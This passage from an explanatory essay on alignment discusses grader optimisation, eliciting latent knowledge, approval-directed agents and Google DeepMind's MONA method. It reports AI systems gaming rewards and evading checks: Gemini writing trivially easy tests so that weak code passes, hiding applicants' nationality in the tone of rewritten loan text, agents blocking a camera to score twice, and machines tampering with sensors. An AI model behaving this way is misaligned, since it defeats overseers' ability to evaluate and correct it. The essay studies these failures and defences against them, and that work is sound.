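Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, or about working hard. A boy who cares about her judgment does just as well by fooling her as by studying, while one who cares about working hard has no reason to fool her. A machine that optimises for the films it predicts the graduate would pick is like the boy who cares about his mother's judgment.

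Turner does not object to grading a machine during training, because the grades can shape its behaviour without becoming what it pursues. He also denies that all planning requires a search for the plan that would seem best out of all possible plans. People usually just compare two or three plans by how good they seem. But his objection covers even ideal graders, including a simulation of what humanity would want on reflection. He was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an equally intelligent actor, and 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. These are personal estimates, not based on experiments.

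One critic replied online that the second boy's mother can fail too. She might accidentally teach him to value difficulty, so that he enrols in harder and harder courses while his marks fall. Similarly, developers who want a machine to care about diamonds might reward it for a convincing picture of diamonds and end up with a machine that pursues pictures. The critic added that considering only three plans is not a safeguard in itself, since something had to select those three, and that a grader only has to be good enough that this particular actor can't exploit its mistakes.

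Turner's follow-up, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, answers that values don't need to withstand such attacks, because they direct the search rather than being its target. Someone who loves learning, for example, avoids things that would trick her into thinking she had learned something. The critic was not convinced, and replied that a machine that cares about diamonds and looks for cheaper ways to make them will come across slightly impure stones and have to decide whether they count, so its search still puts pressure on its own idea of a diamond.

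Turner is right that maximising a fallible score without restriction is a bad design, as the arithmetic suggests. He also shows that a machine that cared directly about the graduate's life would be better, if we had one, but he leaves open whether developers can instil that care more accurately than they can learn her ranking.

### When the film is wrong

The film can also be false, even if the graduate correctly rates what it shows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a machine that predicts what cameras and other sensors will record, and a planner that looks for actions leading to recordings people like. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that the recordings show happy people whatever is really happening.

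The usual example is a machine guarding a diamond in a vault. A thief could take the diamond and make the camera keep showing it. The machine's internal calculations may register the theft even though its predicted video doesn't show it, so one could train a second component, the *reporter*, to answer questions about those calculations. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two things a reporter might learn to be. A *direct translator* reports what the machine has calculated, while a *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would answer.

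| What happens | What the video shows | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The diamond goes and the camera is fooled | The diamond | Yes | No |

If people can supply correct answers only for cases they understand, both reporters do equally well in training. One suggested remedy is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the direct translator distinguishes situations that look identical on video. The Center's counterexample is a reporter that earns this reward by varying its answers at random.

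Russell avoids this problem because his films are accurate by definition. A real assistant would have to assemble its preview from things it can record, such as the graduate's bank balance, messages and photographs. Suppose she would rate the film 10 whether the assistant made her content or only got her to smile in photographs. Making her content would take 4 units of effort, and getting the smiles would take 1. After subtracting effort, the planner scores 6 for making her content and 9 for the smiles, so it arranges the photographs. A perfect model of her preferences wouldn't help, because she does prefer the life that the film appears to show.

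### Approving actions instead of futures

In 2014, Paul Christiano, who later worked on the backflip experiment and the problem of misleading video, proposed *approval-directed agents*. He imagined a machine called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. For each possible action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate it after long thought, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

When Arthur plays chess, he makes the moves Hugh would think are good, which may not be the moves that win. He acts only on ideas that look good to both of them, so the weaker player limits how well he plays. But Hugh never has to evaluate the whole future. Christiano expects careless ratings from Hugh to produce a machine that behaves listlessly, whereas a capable machine with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the mistake. Hugh can also change his mind later, or approve of consulting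 someone wiser.

Judging one action at a time leaves fewer opportunities for a rare, disastrous error than judging whole plans. Suppose a task has five steps with ten options at each. There are 100,000 complete plans, but judging step by step takes only 50 judgments. If one judgment in 1,000 is disastrously wrong, a search over whole plans will almost certainly encounter such an error, while a step-by-step search has about a 5% chance of doing so.

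This advantage depends on keeping the actions small. Critics of Christiano's proposal pointed out that Hugh might give his highest rating to an action whose description brainwashes him. That is unlikely if the options are ten buttons. But if an action can be three paragraphs of text, which is about the usual length of advice to the graduate, there are too many possible actions to count, and Turner expects a capable machine to find some that exploit the overseer.

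### Giving credit for foresight but not for results

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, turned the idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The method is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. It targets hacks that need at least two coordinated steps, such as weakening a test and then passing it.

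At step t, the two training objectives choose an action a as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Ordinary RL:}\quad & \max_a \; r(s_t, a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^{k}\, r(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k})\Big] \\
\text{MONA:}\quad & \max_a \; r^{I}(s_t, a) + r^{A}(s_t, a)
\end{aligned}$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning values an action by its immediate reward plus the rewards the system can expect later. MONA keeps the immediate reward but replaces the later rewards with r^A, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what follows.

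Suppose the graduate's assistant writes a questionnaire about its own advice, and she fills it in a week later. Fair questions would lead to a later reward of 6 and flattering ones to a reward of 9, so ordinary training favours the flattering questions. Under MONA, an overseer who sees no special merit in the flattering questions gives both versions the same approval, so training doesn't favour the flattering one even if she fails to detect the trick.

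Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this using causal diagrams. At each step, a system trained with MONA has an incentive to influence the present situation, the immediate reward and the present approval, but no later state or reward. It can therefore still gain by flattering the overseer now. If a single answer exaggerates the orchestra's prospects and she believes it, MONA rewards the answer just as RLHF would.

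RLHF for chat assistants is already similar to MONA, since developers usually train the model to get a high rating on its next reply. MONA adds an explicit rule that approval must not depend on observed outcomes. Developers can also let the system plan a few steps ahead, accepting more risk of reward hacking in exchange for better performance.

### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues built three environments in which a hack was available. They used the same rewards for both methods in the main comparisons, so the methods differed only in whether later rewards could influence earlier actions.

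In the first test, a version of Gemini wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but very simple tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code, as judged by separate high-quality tests.

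In the second, Gemini rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loans from the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that using nationality would improve Gemini's score. Ordinary training taught Gemini to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, and an English teacher's identical finances as cause for concern. When the researchers swapped the nationality labels, Gemini's performance fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. Under MONA, swapping the labels hardly changed performance, which was about as good as possible without using nationality.

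The researchers had expected a penalty for mentioning nationality to cause the concealment. But in one run they accidentally rewarded open mentions instead, and Gemini still hid the information. They think Gemini already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

The third test was a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. MONA's agent pushed in one box, as intended. Agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the overseer's forecasts less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task at all. Even with very noisy forecasts, though, some planning distance let it perform well without cheating.

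These results show clearly that the mechanism works, but the researchers designed each environment around a known hack, and the two language-model tests had only two steps. Language models, not people, gave the approval in the first two tests, and in the third the researchers calculated it from the behaviour they wanted. In a fourth test, with agents bidding in auctions, ordinary training never settled on the expected collusion, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent.

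### Whether the approver may look at results

In the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues tried to make approval more accurate by checking what happened after the action. They had a fixed copy of the decision-maker complete the task, then used the result as the approval for the summary. The hack returned because the summary could steer the fixed copy too.

They describe six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies them to one step, in which the assistant suggests asking the orchestra for another week:

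| How the approver judges the step | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| She predicts whether it would help her finish the task herself | It excludes plans she couldn't carry out |
| She predicts how useful it will be if the assistant continues | It excludes steps whose point she can't see |
| She asks better forecasters, such as a research team | They may count a trick as a success |
| She finishes the task herself, in reality or a simulator, and looks at the result | The step may nudge her into completing a trick |
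| The assistant finishes the task in a simulator | Tricks that work in the simulator earn approval |
| She waits for the real outcome | This is ordinary reinforcement learning again |

Farquhar and colleagues used the second method in their main experiments. Liang and colleagues' hindsight training, in which evaluators see a simulated outcome before rating advice, is closer to the fifth. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight training is meant to reduce flattery, but they think feedback based on foresight will be safer for future superhuman systems.

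The two groups therefore disagree about whether an evaluator should see outcomes. For advice about televisions, hindsight seems better, because the chatbot has one conversation in which to mislead the buyer and the screen's resolution is easy to check. MONA's restriction looks more valuable for an assistant that spends months managing the graduate's applications, messages and calendar, because that assistant could influence much of the evidence an evaluator would later see.

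### What people would never approve

The restriction also reduces performance. In its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo played Move 37, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer judging the move in advance would probably have rejected it, so Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

They prove that the method can outperform its overseer. If the overseer's approval correctly predicts the value of continuing as an expert would, a perfectly trained system does at least as well as the expert. If it correctly predicts the value of continuing optimally, the system is optimal. But an overseer who could make the second kind of prediction about careers would have little need for an assistant.

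In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems that existed then, because those systems posed limited risks and developers could usually detect and correct reward hacking. They intended it for systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate, and perhaps for earlier ones in settings where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined what happens when approval is imperfect. Using data the original team had released, he confirmed that ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time and intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. MONA with perfect approval led to cheating 0% of the time and intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. He then replaced the perfect approval with learned models. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

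The agent had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may not have learned to do much. Heath's learned approval also subtracted the predicted probability of cheating from that of intended behaviour. This requires somebody to recognise cheating, which MONA was supposed to make unnecessary.

Judging steps can also be expensive. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of training for long tasks, describes a study of mathematics problems in which judging every reasoning step worked significantly better than judging only the final answer, but required 800,000 human labels. Developers might pay for such labels because, as the survey explains, a single reward at the end of a task reveals less about any one step as the task gets longer.

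### Strange plans and comfortable steps

Christiano describes an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. If people approve the design, they are relying on its results to show whether it was good. If they reject every proposal they can't follow, they permanently give up many things the AI could do for them.

Ranking futures lets people judge a plan by where it leads, without understanding how it works. The graduate can prefer a life in a thriving orchestra without understanding every step towards it. But she then depends on the preview, and if she can't understand the plan, she would struggle to tell a good result from a faked one. She also depends on a ranking learned mostly from ordinary lives. A planner that properly discounted its doubtful predictions would avoid many of the same strange plans that an overseer would refuse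 to approve, so some of the performance MONA gives up is performance nobody could have achieved safely.

The opposite problem is that people can reach a bad future through steps that each seem sensible. Suppose fifty conveniences lead from an ordinary life to life on Russell's cruise ship. Each adds 0.08 to a comfort score that starts at 6 and subtracts 0.14 from an independence score that starts at 7. An overseer who notices each gain but thinks each loss is too small to matter will approve all fifty, and independence will fall to 0. Someone who had watched a truthful film of the ship beforehand might have refused at the start.

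Under MONA, the overseer considers future usefulness, so in principle she could refuse the first convenience, but only if she saw where the series was heading and judged that she didn't want to go there. The choice between the two approaches should therefore take into account which mistake is more likely. If a machine can find plans nobody understands and can tamper with the evidence, that is a reason to approve steps. A reason to compare whole futures as well is that people may see each slow change clearly but seldom consider what the changes add up to.

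### The approver's own ranking of futures

An overseer can't judge whether a step is useful without some idea of what it should be useful for. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's authors, describes the standard as a human's sense of whether actions are generally good. That sense has to include a view of how much better some futures are than others.

In Christiano's bridge example, Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse if he drives across, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Suppose Hugh instead gives a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.9 and a collapse −1,000. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01, so Arthur takes the detour. Hugh rates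 actions in both cases, but only the second set of ratings reflects how bad a collapse would be.

The graduate's assistant needs the same kind of information from whoever approves its steps. A stranger who approves a reply accepting the orchestra's offer relies on a view about music, money and family, either his own or his guess at the graduate's. If the graduate approves the steps herself on the night of the offer, she will approve a polite refusal to avoid the quarrel. The developer has avoided writing down a ranking of her future lives, but still has to decide whose ranking the approver should use and whether to ask her while her parents are in the next room.
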